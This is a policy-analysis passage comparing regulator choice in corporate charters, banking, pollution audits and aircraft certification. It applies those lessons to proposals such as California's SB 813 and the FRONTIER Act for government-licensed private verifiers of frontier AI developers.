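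They also wrote that real competition could develop later, and it has. After a Delaware judge canceled Musk's pay package in 2024, Texas and Nevada passed laws to attract companies. One Texas law lets a company stop shareholders from suing on its behalf unless they own a minimum stake, which can be as high as 3 percent. In a company worth $10 billion, that would be $300 million of shares. A federal court applied the law in 2026 to dismiss a suit by a Southwest Airlines shareholder who owned 100 shares, according to A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026). ("DExit" is the nickname for companies leaving Delaware.)

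Delaware's main response was a 2025 law that made it harder to challenge controlling owners. The state's supreme court upheld the law in February 2026 (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor*, 2026).

The number of departures is small but growing. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) found that Delaware gained four large public companies through such moves in 2022 and 2023, then lost a net 11 between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2025. Mondaq's *Reincorporation Considerations* counted about 60 public companies that had changed their legal home since January 2024. Roughly half left Delaware, but about 30 percent moved there. Companies going public may be a better guide to the future. Delaware's share of them fell from over 80 percent in 2022–2024 to just under 62 percent in 2025, according to *DExit* (2026).

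Delaware's incorporation business is in little danger of collapse. More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are still incorporated there, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) notes that private companies, which attract far less attention, provide about two-thirds of the state's revenue from incorporation. Delaware changed its law anyway, which suggests that a regulator may yield before it has lost much money.

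It is unclear whether the new law worked, and nobody knows how many companies would have left without it. A lawyer quoted in Daily Journal's *Delaware Fights to Keep its Corporate Crown Amid the Rising 'DExit' Trend* (2026) thought it had stemmed the departures. But the same article reported that ten companies had already moved to Texas by mid-May 2026, more than in all of 2025.

Owners with a lot of control made many of these decisions. *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas* (Revell, 2026) reports that Dell's move won 97 percent approval, but A&O Shearman points out that Michael Dell and the investment firm Silver Lake had enough votes to pass it by themselves. Texas Capital Bancshares proposed the same move and lost the vote in April 2026, after the two main firms that advise shareholders on voting opposed it. A vote can therefore protect investors, as long as the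 people who want the move do not control the result.

Evidence from share prices is inconclusive so far. The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026) examined 47 announcements of proposed moves and found an average change of −0.22 percent on the day, too small to distinguish from chance. The study could reliably detect only an average effect of about 1.1 percent or more, so it could easily miss a 1 percent loss, as in the earlier example of managers who take $100 million from a $10 billion company. It also relied partly on AI tools, and many of the announcement dates had not yet been checked.

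AI developers already take part in the market for corporate charters. Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, notes that Musk's xAI was incorporated in Nevada and calls the recent changes in state law a race to the bottom. The price evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Charters also mainly affect relations between managers and shareholders, so even a clear answer on whether states are racing to the bottom would reveal little about how companies choose an overseer when people outside the company bear the harm.

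### Two examiners in the same bank

Bank failures hurt others besides the owners, including borrowers, the deposit insurance fund and sometimes taxpayers. American banks can choose between a federal and a state charter, and the choice affects who supervises them. Simply comparing federally chartered banks with state-chartered ones would be misleading, because riskier banks might prefer one charter.

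Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi avoided this problem in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). State and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually switching every 12 or 18 months on a schedule the banks do not control. Both apply the same rules and rate banks on the same scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), so the study could compare two regulators' judgments of the same bank.

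Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital under federal examiners, so the difference affected their behavior as well as their ratings. In states where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid.

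The evidence on ratings is very strong because of the fixed schedule. The link to failures is weaker, since states differ in many other ways. The study found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, where a strict rating might reduce lending, and some had fewer resources. An honest regulator can therefore still be too lenient, and rules on changing jobs would not fix that.

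Richard Rosen's *Is Three a Crowd?* (2003), which studied banks that changed their main federal regulator, was more positive about choice. On the whole, banks that switched earned higher returns afterward, and Rosen found no general sign that they became more likely to fail. This fits the view that competition lets a bank leave a regulator that understands its business poorly. But the banks chose when to switch, often as part of a larger change such as a merger or a new strategy, which could have raised their returns anyway.

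Less reassuringly, the Federal Reserve economist Marcelo Rezende later found that banks that switched regulators tended to get better ratings from the new one than similar banks it already supervised (*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, 2014). A regulator that wants new members has an obvious reason to be generous to them at first.

### Countrywide and the Office of Thrift Supervision

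In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, changed its bank's charter. The change moved the bank from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised savings institutions. Executives who attended meetings about the move later told The Washington Post that the OTS had presented itself as the less antagonistic regulator.

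The OTS relied on fees from the institutions it supervised, so it needed large institutions. A Senate investigation found that Washington Mutual provided 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue. In the earlier example of a regulator funded equally by five AI developers, each would provide a larger share, 20 percent.

Three large lenders supervised by the OTS failed or needed rescue in 2008. Countrywide agreed in January to be bought by Bank of America. The acquisition later cost Bank of America tens of billions of dollars. IndyMac failed in July, and Washington Mutual failed in September, in the largest bank failure in American history. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured Washington Mutual's deposits, had wanted its own examiners to look more closely at the bank's loans, but the OTS had resisted.

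Switching regulators did not cause most of Countrywide's losses. The company had made many of its worst loans before it switched in March 2007, and banks that never changed regulators also needed rescuing. The case is better evidence of why a company switches, and of how a regulator behaves when it needs the company's fees, than of how much damage the switch did.

Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and gave most of its work to the regulator that Countrywide had left. The same law generally prevents a bank from changing its charter while it is under a serious enforcement order, unless the regulator that issued the order does not object. A similar rule could stop an AI developer from switching regulators just before being refused a license.

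### Factory audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. An auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, and kept it for the rest. For the selected factories, the researchers assigned each auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians revisited some of the factories and repeated the measurements to check the auditors. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

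Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for one common air pollutant, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain as honest error.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical variation among factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

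This is the best evidence in any of these industries that the way an overseer is chosen and paid can change real harm, because the researchers assigned factories to the new system at random. But the experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show how much randomly assigning auditors or repeating their measurements would achieve without the other. The factories also had reason to fear a truthful report, because the regulator could fine or close them. Gujarat later adopted random assignment of auditors for its regular audits.

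### Boeing's own certifiers

The FAA lets aircraft makers do some of the certification of their own designs. Boeing chose and paid the employees who did this work, and the FAA supervised them. Such delegation is common because the agency has too few engineers to check every part, and manufacturers usually know the design best. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

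The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing first described a version that could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. The software also relied on a single sensor. When that sensor gave false readings on two flights, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not recover.

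A House committee investigation, published in September 2020, found that one of Boeing's pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator test and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

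Delegation was not solely to blame, since the committee also criticized FAA managers for siding with Boeing against the agency's own experts. One disaster also does not show that delegation usually fails, because most aircraft certified this way have excellent safety records. Congress kept the system in 2020 but required the FAA to approve the employees a company selects, and required companies to disclose more about safety-critical software.

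Boeing's losses also fit poorly with the earlier model, in which a company that pays for enough of the harm chooses the safer course. That works only if the people in charge foresee the harm. Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months in the United States, which cost Boeing around $20 billion. Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid this, but its managers were racing to compete with a new Airbus and badly underestimated the danger.

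### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who bears most of the harm | Who pays the overseer | Check by a higher authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company charters | Shareholders | The company, through state taxes | Limited federal rules | No reliable effect on value |
| State-chartered banks | Owners, borrowers and the deposit insurance fund | The bank, for state supervision | A federal examiner takes alternate turns | State examiners were more lenient |
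| OTS | Owners, borrowers and the deposit insurance fund | The bank | The FDIC, with limited access | Several very large failures |
| Gujarat, old system | People near the factory | The factory | Little checking of readings | Most violations went unreported |
| Gujarat, new system | People near the factory | A central fund | Technicians repeat some measurements | 80 percent fewer false reports, less pollution |
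| Boeing 737 MAX | Passengers and crews, then Boeing | Boeing | The FAA, with incomplete information | Two crashes |

Companies paid their overseers in nearly all the bad cases, but also in cases that worked well, such as most aircraft certification. The quality of the check on the overseer seems at least as important. The OTS, Boeing's certifiers and the old Gujarat auditors each had a government body above or beside them, but those bodies, respectively, could not see the loans properly, did not know about the simulator test, and relied on false readings. In Gujarat's new system, someone went back to the factory and measured again. An agency that oversees private AI verifiers would similarly need access to the models as well as the verifiers' reports.

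### What would work for a few AI developers

Central payment is the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy, and the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation already includes a fund for it. Random assignment is harder to copy because there are few frontier developers. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, so an auditor had little reason to worry about losing one as a client. With six developers and three examiners, each examiner would have two clients at a time and would probably be assigned to all six within a few years. An examiner might go easy on a developer that could later complain to the officials who renew the examiner's approval.

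Random repeat checks are also less likely to catch false results when there are few decisions to check. Suppose an auditor files 50 readings, five of them false, and the government repeats a random 20 percent. The chance of catching at least one false reading is about 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. An AI examiner might make only one decisive finding a year about a developer, such as whether its safeguards stop attacks on power stations. If that finding is false, a 20 percent check has only a 20 percent chance of catching it. The government would have to repeat every important test, which should be affordable with so few developers.

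The bank study's method suits a small industry better. It compared two examiners' judgments of the same bank, so it did not need similar banks. If two equally strict examiners assessed the same six AI models, each would give the harsher assessment about half the time, and the chance that the same examiner was harsher on all six would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 percent. A consistent difference in strictness would therefore be detectable within a year, without waiting for a disaster.

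The banks' schedule would not work for AI developers, however, because a bank changes fairly little in 12 months, while a developer may have replaced its model by then. A lower rating might only mean that the new model is worse. The two examiners would have to test the same version at about the same time. Even then, the stricter examiner might be too cautious, though a test with a planted flaw could settle some disagreements.

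Boeing's failure to explain the new MCAS is especially relevant to AI because AI products change quickly. The FAA had about five years to certify the MAX and still lost track of one change. An AI developer may alter its safeguards, or give its model new tools, every few weeks. An approval would soon be out of date unless the developer had to report any change that could increase the danger and the examiner could see the current version without asking.

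The largest difference between these industries and AI is how quickly mistakes come to light. A technician can measure a factory's smoke the same day. Hundreds of American banks failed after 2008, enough for researchers to link failures to lenient examiners. The two MAX crashes came less than five months apart, and the FAA could then ground every aircraft. AI catastrophes may be too rare to expose a bad examiner for many years. Early results from AI examiners could therefore resemble Rosen's study, in which banks that switched regulators earned more and seemed no more likely to fail. That is moderately good news for banks, because they fail often enough for a real increase to show up in the data, but the same result for a handful of AI developers would be almost no evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

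## Private verifiers licensed by government

Several recent proposals would have the government license private organizations to examine AI developers, rather than examine the developers itself. Lawmakers usually call such a body an independent verification organization (IVO), or verifier. The proposals differ on whether a developer must hire one and on what the developer gains from a good result.

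### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark first published this idea in 2019, and their *Regulatory Markets* (2026) gives the fullest version of it. Hadfield also proposed the national registry of models. Clark works at Anthropic, which would probably have to buy the oversight they describe.

They see a problem with each of the usual choices. Legislators and agencies cannot turn a goal such as safety into technical requirements quickly enough. Industry standards bodies have the technical knowledge, but relying on them lets unelected people decide how much risk the public should bear.

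Hadfield and Clark propose that the government set the outcome, either as a number, such as how often a bank may approve a fraudulent payment, or as a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for driverless cars. Private regulators would apply for a license by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, and the government would audit the regulators to check whether they achieved the outcome.

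Suppose the government decides that ordinary customers must not be able to use an AI model to disable a power station. One private regulator might hire experts to attack Larkfield's safeguards every month, while another might run software that samples customers' requests and checks them for signs of misuse. Larkfield would have to choose one of them, and that regulator could write detailed rules and punish Larkfield for breaking them. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods of oversight, which they doubt the public sector would build. They also expect a private regulator to hold licenses in several countries, so each country would not have to invent its own methods.

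Proponents of licensed private regulators don't claim that the model would work everywhere. Their examples suggest it would work best where harms are frequent enough to measure, as with fraudulent payments and car accidents. AI disasters are too rare for that, so a government would have to judge a private regulator's methods rather than its results, which requires some of the technical knowledge the government was relying on the regulator to provide.

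### Ball's voluntary version

Under Ball's 2025 proposal, developers could decline private oversight. A safe harbor would protect those that joined and met the heightened standard of care, but only from tort claims (claims for injury or damage) over customers' misuse. It would not block claims under civil rights or consumer protection law. The government could approve any number of private bodies, all of which would have to attract developers that were free to stay out.

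That option limits how demanding a private body can be. In the earlier example, Larkfield had $10 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster costing more than its assets, and victims could prove their case half the time. Its expected liability was 0.01 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $50 million a year. If Larkfield considered only these claims, it would pay at most $50 million a year for protection from them, but the strict regulator in that example cost $300 million. The protection would be worth even less to a newcomer with few assets, because bankruptcy already shields it from most of a large claim.

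A voluntary scheme protects developers from a bad regulator, since they can leave it and accept ordinary liability, but the victims of misuse have no such choice. When a developer joins, they lose their claim against it, and in return they are less likely to be harmed, provided the heightened standard works.

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes private verification, when he wrote the paper. Fathom later turned his idea into model legislation, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI.

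### What California enacted

California's SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records. Legislators then replaced its contents with a safe harbor for AI developers. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes the bill's successive versions. The first version about AI would have made certification by an approved private body a defense to claims for injury or property damage. The next would have created only a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to disprove. Legislators then dropped the presumption as well.

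They also dropped a plan for a new state commission. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and more advanced ones for safety. The final law gives a smaller role to the state's Government Operations Agency.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider each applicant's expertise, methods and conflicts of interest. An IVO may take a fee at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any relevant changes in its funding.

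The law expressly leaves developers free to operate without an IVO or an audit. The final version has no safe harbor, so in a lawsuit over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Larkfield could show a jury that it had passed an audit, and the jury could still find it careless. LawAI's essay says SB 813 failed, but only its liability shield did.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework" and the first of its kind in the country. Connecticut has a fair claim to being first, since LawAI reports that the state enacted a pilot program in the spring that lets it approve up to five IVOs. Their certification would help a company in court but not fully shield it. Virginia has only ordered a study.

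A companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more generally. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registration is a weaker check than IVO status because the law does not require the agency to judge an auditor's competence before registering it.

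Registered auditors may not examine their own work or assign an audit to anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. They must state the limits of each audit and keep their evidence for 10 years. The agency can remove an auditor for a violation after giving it a chance to respond. An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars the individuals doing an audit from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit.

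Neither law makes a developer buy an audit, so demand has to come from elsewhere. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, who founded an institute to promote AI audits, expects pressure from large customers, insurers and investors. It seems plausible that a bank would press for audits to protect its own records, but less plausible that it would do so to prevent catastrophic harm to strangers, from which it would lose little.

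### The FRONTIER Act's scheme, step by step

The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. Under the July text of the bill, posted by Representative Trahan's office on her website, a private body would apply to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security for a license. The application would explain how the body planned to test developers' safeguards, follow up on its recommendations and keep its methods current. It would also name the body's subcontractors and describe its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding that every element of the plan was adequate and that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry.

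Independence is difficult to define for a business whose fees all come from AI developers. The bill leaves the details to regulations, which must cover conflicts of interest and the reporting of funding sources. For the ordinary yearly audit that large developers need, the bill itself bans financial interests between the auditor and the developer, and any payment that depends on the result. The regulations should apply at least those bans to the verifiers, because their job is more important.

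A very large developer would have to hire a verifier within a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, and that license followed a year later, the deadline would be March 1, 2029. This deadline would apply to every very large developer, even if the verifier had room for only one client. If no applicant qualified for a license, there would be no deadline.

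The developer would have to give its verifier access to staff, systems and uncensored records. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier would have to disclose any important limit on its access. The verifier would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months.

Suppose Larkfield's verifier finishes a report on March 1. It sends the report to Larkfield and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Larkfield can't negotiate over the final wording before officials see it. Larkfield has until March 15 to explain how it will carry out the recommendations. The verifier then has seven days, until March 22 at the latest, to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. By March 31, Larkfield must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion and publish the original report with sensitive details removed.

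Officials could order another assessment at any time, for example to repeat the verifier's findings or to check that Larkfield had made the promised corrections. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then consider an emergency order.

The verifier could not stop a release. Larkfield could receive an unfavorable opinion, publish the report and keep selling the model unless the Secretary intervened. This makes the verifier much weaker than the private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's model, who could impose penalties themselves.

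In another respect, the bill gives verifiers more power than Hadfield and Clark would. They want elected governments to decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas the bill leaves a private verifier to weigh each model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could agree that a model might speed up cancer research and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a deadly cyberattack, yet disagree about whether the benefit justifies the risk. Regulations could settle some of these disagreements by setting a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of disaster.

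### Losing the license

The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license on findings that include a misleading plan, serious failure to follow the plan, loss of independence, obsolete methods and failure to perform the verifier's duties. A verifier would also lose its license if models it had verified did not meet the bill's standard, unless it showed that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the models fell short because the developer did not make the correction.

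That exception gives the verifier a good reason to report problems in writing. It could also lead verifiers to list every conceivable weakness, so that whatever went wrong would already be in the report. This is harder to do because the verifier must also recommend an adequate correction, and a vague warning would not protect it.

Revocation matters a great deal because the bill removes most of the threat of lawsuits against verifiers. A licensed verifier could not be sued over losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A power company that lost $2 billion in equipment could not sue the verifier even if the verifier had deliberately hidden the danger. The immunity does not extend to developers, so the bill offers them no safe harbor.

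The immunity has a sensible reason, since few firms would accept a fee of perhaps $20 million to assess a model if one mistake could expose them to claims of $100 billion. The threat of lawsuits would also do little to improve their work, because a verifier with $50 million in assets could never pay more than that. If the chance of a disaster were 1 percent a year, the verifier's expected loss from lawsuits would be at most $500,000 a year. But lawsuits also bring out internal documents, so the immunity would make it harder for the public to learn why a verifier had missed a danger.

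What remains is the verifier's interest in keeping its license. (It also has a reputation to protect, and lying to a federal agency is already a crime.) Suppose it has k clients and earns a yearly profit of m from each. Being strict with one client takes extra work, which costs e, and creates a chance q that the client will leave. Being lenient creates a chance r that the verifier will lose its license and all its clients. Counting one year's profit, strictness pays if

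r × k × m > q × m + e.

Suppose a verifier has three clients and earns $10 million in profit from each. Treating one of them strictly would take $2 million in extra work and carry a 50 percent chance of losing that client. Strictness is then more profitable only if r, the chance that a lenient verifier loses its license, exceeds 7/30, or about 23 percent. With only one client, r has to exceed 70 percent. If nobody noticed leniency until a disaster happened, r might be 1 percent, and the threat of revocation would have almost no effect. The Commerce Department would therefore have to find poor work itself, well before anyone was hurt.

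### Whether developers would hire the easiest verifier

LawAI's main objection to these schemes is that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. The Gujarat pollution audits showed that this arrangement can fail badly, and a developer that bears little of the possible harm has a strong incentive to choose a lenient verifier.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is more optimistic about the FRONTIER Act. It argues that the bill uses the expertise, capacity and competitive incentives of private specialists while the Commerce Department sets the licensing criteria. Licensing addresses part of the objection, because a verifier with no serious tests could not get a license and developers would choose only among bodies that officials had approved.

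But letting developers choose their verifier can produce bad results even if every verifier is honest and equally strict. Suppose each of three verifiers has a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving an inadequate set of safeguards, and that their mistakes are independent. If officials assign one of them, the chance of a wrong approval is 20 percent. If Larkfield can describe its safeguards to all three and hire whichever sounds most favorable, the chance that at least one would wrongly approve them is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent, even if Larkfield doesn't bribe or pressure anyone. The difference would be smaller in practice because real verifiers would share some blind spots.

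The July text limits this kind of shopping after a verifier has started work, because officials see each report as soon as Larkfield does, so firing the verifier would not hide a bad one. But the text sets no fixed term for verifiers and doesn't expressly ban dismissing one after an unfavorable report. It also doesn't require a developer to disclose which other verifiers it approached. Requiring this would be an inexpensive improvement, since officials could then ask the rejected verifiers what they thought of Larkfield's safeguards.

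Other plans protect the verifier's independence even less. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act with proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI. Fathom considers OpenAI's the weakest because developers would hire their own auditors, who would need no government license and face no rules on financial independence. Fathom has a stake in licensed verification, but its criticism is consistent with the Gujarat evidence.

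### Paying regulators to be vigilant

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how a government should reward private regulators. In the model, 50 regulators oversee 50 companies racing to build a new AI system. A company that skips safety work develops faster and usually wins the race, but it may cause a disaster. Each regulator first decides whether to pay for high-quality testing. Companies see this decision and then choose whether to be safe. Regulators that pay for the testing catch some unsafe companies and slow them down, and the others catch none.

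Bova and colleagues found that paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch stops motivating good testing once companies become safe. Suppose good testing costs a regulator $1 million and the bounty is $3 million. If the testing scares companies into being safe, the good regulator earns no bounty and loses $1 million, while a careless one loses nothing. Regulators then stop paying for good tests, and companies become unsafe again.

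Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives," in which the government pays every regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behavior it should have found. With a payment of $3 million, the good regulator in the example keeps $2 million even when all its companies are safe. The careless regulator loses its payment if officials discover what it missed.

The scheme depends on how often those officials discover failures. If g is the payment and d is the chance that officials discover the failure, the careless regulator expects to keep g × (1 − d). Good testing that costs $1 million pays only if g × d is more than $1 million. With a $3 million payment, officials would have to discover more than a third of the failures. If they discovered only a tenth, the payment would have to exceed $10 million. Bova and colleagues also stress that the government must be able to monitor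 the market, and warn that overly generous payments could slow companies whose systems pose little risk.

They found that regulatory markets balanced safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation did when the risks were uncertain. This gives Hadfield and Clark some support, but the model matches companies with regulators and does not let them shop for an easy one, so it provides little evidence about the central objection. It is more useful as a guide to how regulators should be rewarded. The FRONTIER Act's revocation rule already resembles a vigilant incentive, since a verifier keeps its license unless it misses something important. The difference is that the developer would pay the verifier and may prefer that it miss things.

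### Insurers who risk their own money

LawAI would replace the hired verifier with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that wrongly judged a developer safe would pay for the mistake from its own capital.

Suppose an insurer sells Larkfield $2 billion of cover. If the chance of a full claim is 1 percent a year, the insurer would pay an average of $20 million a year. If the chance is actually 3 percent, it would pay an average of $60 million, so discovering the higher risk is worth up to $40 million a year to the insurer. A verifier that underestimated the risk in the same way would lose nothing unless officials noticed. The developer would choose and pay the insurer, just as it would a verifier, but an insurer that ignored danger to win the business would lose money on average.

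The loss might not come for many years. If the chance of a claim is 3 percent a year, there is about a 74 percent chance of no claim in ten years, and the managers who sold the policy might have collected their bonuses and left before one arrives. The insurer also loses nothing beyond the policy limit. And insurance works only if the developer can be liable, so a safe harbor like Ball's would remove much of the insurer's reason to be careful.

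The insurer also needs information. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers often cannot see which AI models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that cyber insurers never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security. The paper is mainly about businesses that use AI, and an insurer covering a few frontier developers could insist on much better access. It would still need testers as skilled as a verifier's.

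Insurers and verifiers may therefore work better together. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers legal access to a developer's systems, which an insurer would otherwise have to negotiate for. Congress could require developers to carry insurance and send their insurer the full verification report. An insurer that lost money because of a careless verifier would have a strong reason to charge that verifier's other clients more.

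### Comparing the remedies

The earlier condition for strictness allows a rough comparison of changes in how developers hire verifiers. The table again assumes three clients, $10 million in profit from each and $2 million in extra work. The chance of losing the client under a fixed term is also invented.

| Arrangement | Chance that a strict verifier loses the client | Chance of revocation needed to make strictness pay | In the July text? |
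|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and can leave at any time | 50 percent | 23 percent | Yes |
| Pooled fees, but the developer still chooses | 50 percent | 23 percent | No |
| Fixed term that the developer may renew | 20 percent | 13 percent | No |
| Assignment by the agency | 0 percent | 7 percent | No |

Pooled fees do little by themselves. If all developers paid into a fund that paid the verifiers, Larkfield could no longer withhold a payment. But it could still switch verifiers, and the fund would then pay the new one. Pooling helps mainly when the agency also assigns the verifiers, because a developer then controls neither the choice of verifier nor the payment.

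A fixed term of, say, three years would let a verifier deliver bad news in the first year without immediately losing its client. Near the end of the term, it would start to worry about renewal. Congress could forbid renewal, but with only three verifiers, Larkfield would have used all of them after nine years.

Assignment has the largest effect in the table and also stops Larkfield from picking the most favorable of several honest opinions. Its main drawback is that officials may choose badly. They might send a verifier that specializes in biological weapons to a developer whose main danger is cyberattacks, or favor a verifier with political connections. Random assignment among qualified verifiers would reduce favoritism.

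Even with assignment, a verifier could save $2 million by doing careless work, so officials would still need to check its work. If they repeated one assessment in ten and always spotted leniency, a lenient verifier would face a 10 percent chance of revocation. That would be enough to deter leniency with assignment, but not with a fixed term or free choice. Repeating one in four would be enough under every arrangement in the table. The July text allows repeat assessments but doesn't require them or specify who would conduct or pay for them.

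The threat to revoke a verifier's license is also credible only if developers can switch to another verifier. In 2005 federal prosecutors agreed not to put the accounting firm KPMG on trial over illegal tax shelters, after the collapse of Arthur Andersen had left only four large auditors. The Commerce Department would face the same difficulty if it had licensed only two or three verifiers. Milder penalties would help, but the July text sets no fines for verifiers. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include large AI companies, recommends regular tests of competence, peer review and published disciplinary decisions. These would be easier to use than revocation against a verifier that the industry could not do without.

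### Whether enough capable verifiers exist

Congress has not created a federal IVO license, and California may not publish its selection criteria until 2028. Many companies already evaluate AI systems. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes firms that attack models to find weaknesses, supply experts such as doctors to judge systems in their field, or sell testing software. Few of these jobs prepare a company to decide whether a frontier developer has adequately controlled the risk of a catastrophe.

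The organizations with the most relevant experience often have close ties to the field they would judge. The funders of Brundage's institute include Fathom and an AI insurance company, and Fortune reports that it also accepts donations from employees of frontier developers, but not from executives. Such ties do not make an organization biased, but they make it hard to set a rule on independence. A strict rule would shrink an already small pool of testers, while a loose one would make the license less credible.

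The market may also be too small for much competition. Suppose six developers each pay $20 million a year, and a competent verifier needs $30 million a year for specialists, secure offices and computing power. Two verifiers with three clients each would make $30 million apiece in profit, the figure used in the earlier calculations. Four verifiers would give developers more choice, but each would take in only $30 million and make no profit. Losing the license would then cost a verifier almost nothing, so the threat of revocation would stop working.

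Fathom leaves open whether there should be a single verifier or a competitive market. Based on these figures, two or three verifiers might be a reasonable compromise, although the answer would change if fees were higher or if Congress required many more companies to hire a verifier. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and independence.

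The bill would also let a verifier subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole. A large auditing firm could examine Larkfield's management and security, for example, and hire a small laboratory to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Scarce specialists could then contribute without each having to build a full verification business. The laboratory would have to meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest as the auditing firm.
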